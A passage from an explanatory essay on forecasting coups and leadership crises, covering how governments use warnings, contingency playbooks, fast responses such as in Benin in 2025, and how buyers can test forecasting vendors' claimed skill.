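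Better warnings don't always lead to action. Before the Rwandan genocide in 1994, the United Nations had plenty of evidence of danger but poor systems for analysing it. Murphy and colleagues also blame widespread apathy, which no forecast would have changed. There seems to be no public account of what officials did with the Duke team's 2014 warning about Thailand. American agencies had much more specific warning of the Wagner mutiny, and the US government chose to stay out of it.

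We know little about how often forecasts change what governments do. We can't learn this from public accounts of famous failures, because a warning that led to successful quiet diplomacy might never become public. Agencies could learn more by recording, for each warning, who received it, what they did and what they would have done without it.

The Council on Foreign Relations playbook of July 2026 advises American officials to draw up contingency plans for the countries where a leadership crisis would most affect American interests, "rather than attempting to predict leadership crises", and not to count on advance warning. These countries include nuclear powers, major allies and rivals, and hosts of military bases that would be hard to replace. The advice fits the cost-loss rule, because a large possible loss can justify a cheap, long-lasting plan even when the probability is low and uncertain.

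The playbook also lists what officials must do once a crisis starts. In the first 12 hours they should find out where the original leader is, who supports each side and whether evacuation routes are open. Between 24 and 72 hours they should carry out any evacuation and list American aid to the government. Embassy staff can do some of this work in advance, for example by mapping routes and getting to know people outside the ruling circle. *Short-Fuse Crisis Checklist* (Stares and Ladnier, 2026) is a shorter guide for crises with only days or hours of warning, and it starts with the first six hours.

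Decision-makers can prepare for crises in general because crises have a lot in common. The Council on Foreign Relations' *American Crisis Management for a New Era* cites an earlier finding that about a dozen recurring types of instability, including coups, caused most American foreign policy crises after the Cold War. The United Nations can prepare in a similar way, because many of the people who would need a plan are already in place. According to the International Peace Institute (2025), it has a presence in every country that has recently had an unconstitutional change of government.

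A fast response can matter more than a forecast of the exact day. When soldiers tried to overthrow President Patrice Talon of Benin in 2025, he escaped and loyal troops held the main institutions. Nigeria bombed the plotters' positions at his request, France supplied intelligence, and the coup collapsed within hours. Talon may have escaped partly by luck, but his allies were able to help because they could act the same day.

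The playbook urges officials to act at early signs of trouble, such as cancelled elections or a leader's attempt to extend his term, because the United States has the most leverage before a coup. It also tells them to watch for mutinies, salary cuts and the dismissal of senior officers. An official who acts on these signs is making a forecast, even without a number. Many countries show at least one, so a statistical ranking could help officials choose which countries to deal with first.

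### What to ask before buying forecasts

A company that sells coup forecasts should be able to show every forecast it has issued, with proof that each was made before the outcome. Its successes alone are weak evidence of skill, because some can come from chance. Suppose a company flags 25 of 161 countries at random, and five countries have a coup attempt that year. There is a 57% chance that at least one of the five is on the list, and the company could then truthfully advertise that it had warned of that attempt.

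The buyer should next ask for the base rate and for the score a forecaster would get by using only that rate. If the company can't beat that score on the same questions, its forecasts add nothing to a figure the buyer could look up for free.

A buyer should count false alarms at the threshold it would use. An embassy can tolerate 49 false alarms for every correct one if it only updates its plans in response, but not if it evacuates its staff. The buyer should first estimate what it would lose by acting and what loss it would avoid, use those estimates to set the threshold, and then ask how many alarms the system would have raised at that threshold.

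If the company claims to predict what leaders will do, the buyer should ask for its scores on leaders' decisions separately from those on elections, share prices and economic data. The number of decisions scored matters as much as the score. An honest company may well answer that it has too few cases to tell how accurate its forecasts are, which would be more informative than an excellent average over thousands of unrelated questions.

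Finally, the buyer needs to know what information the system had when it made each forecast. Because a language model can copy human forecasts, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) proposes measuring how much a system improves on the human crowd. To test whether the system can forecast without copying, a buyer can ask for its scores on questions that had no market price or public forecast. A mutiny in a small country is unlikely to have either.
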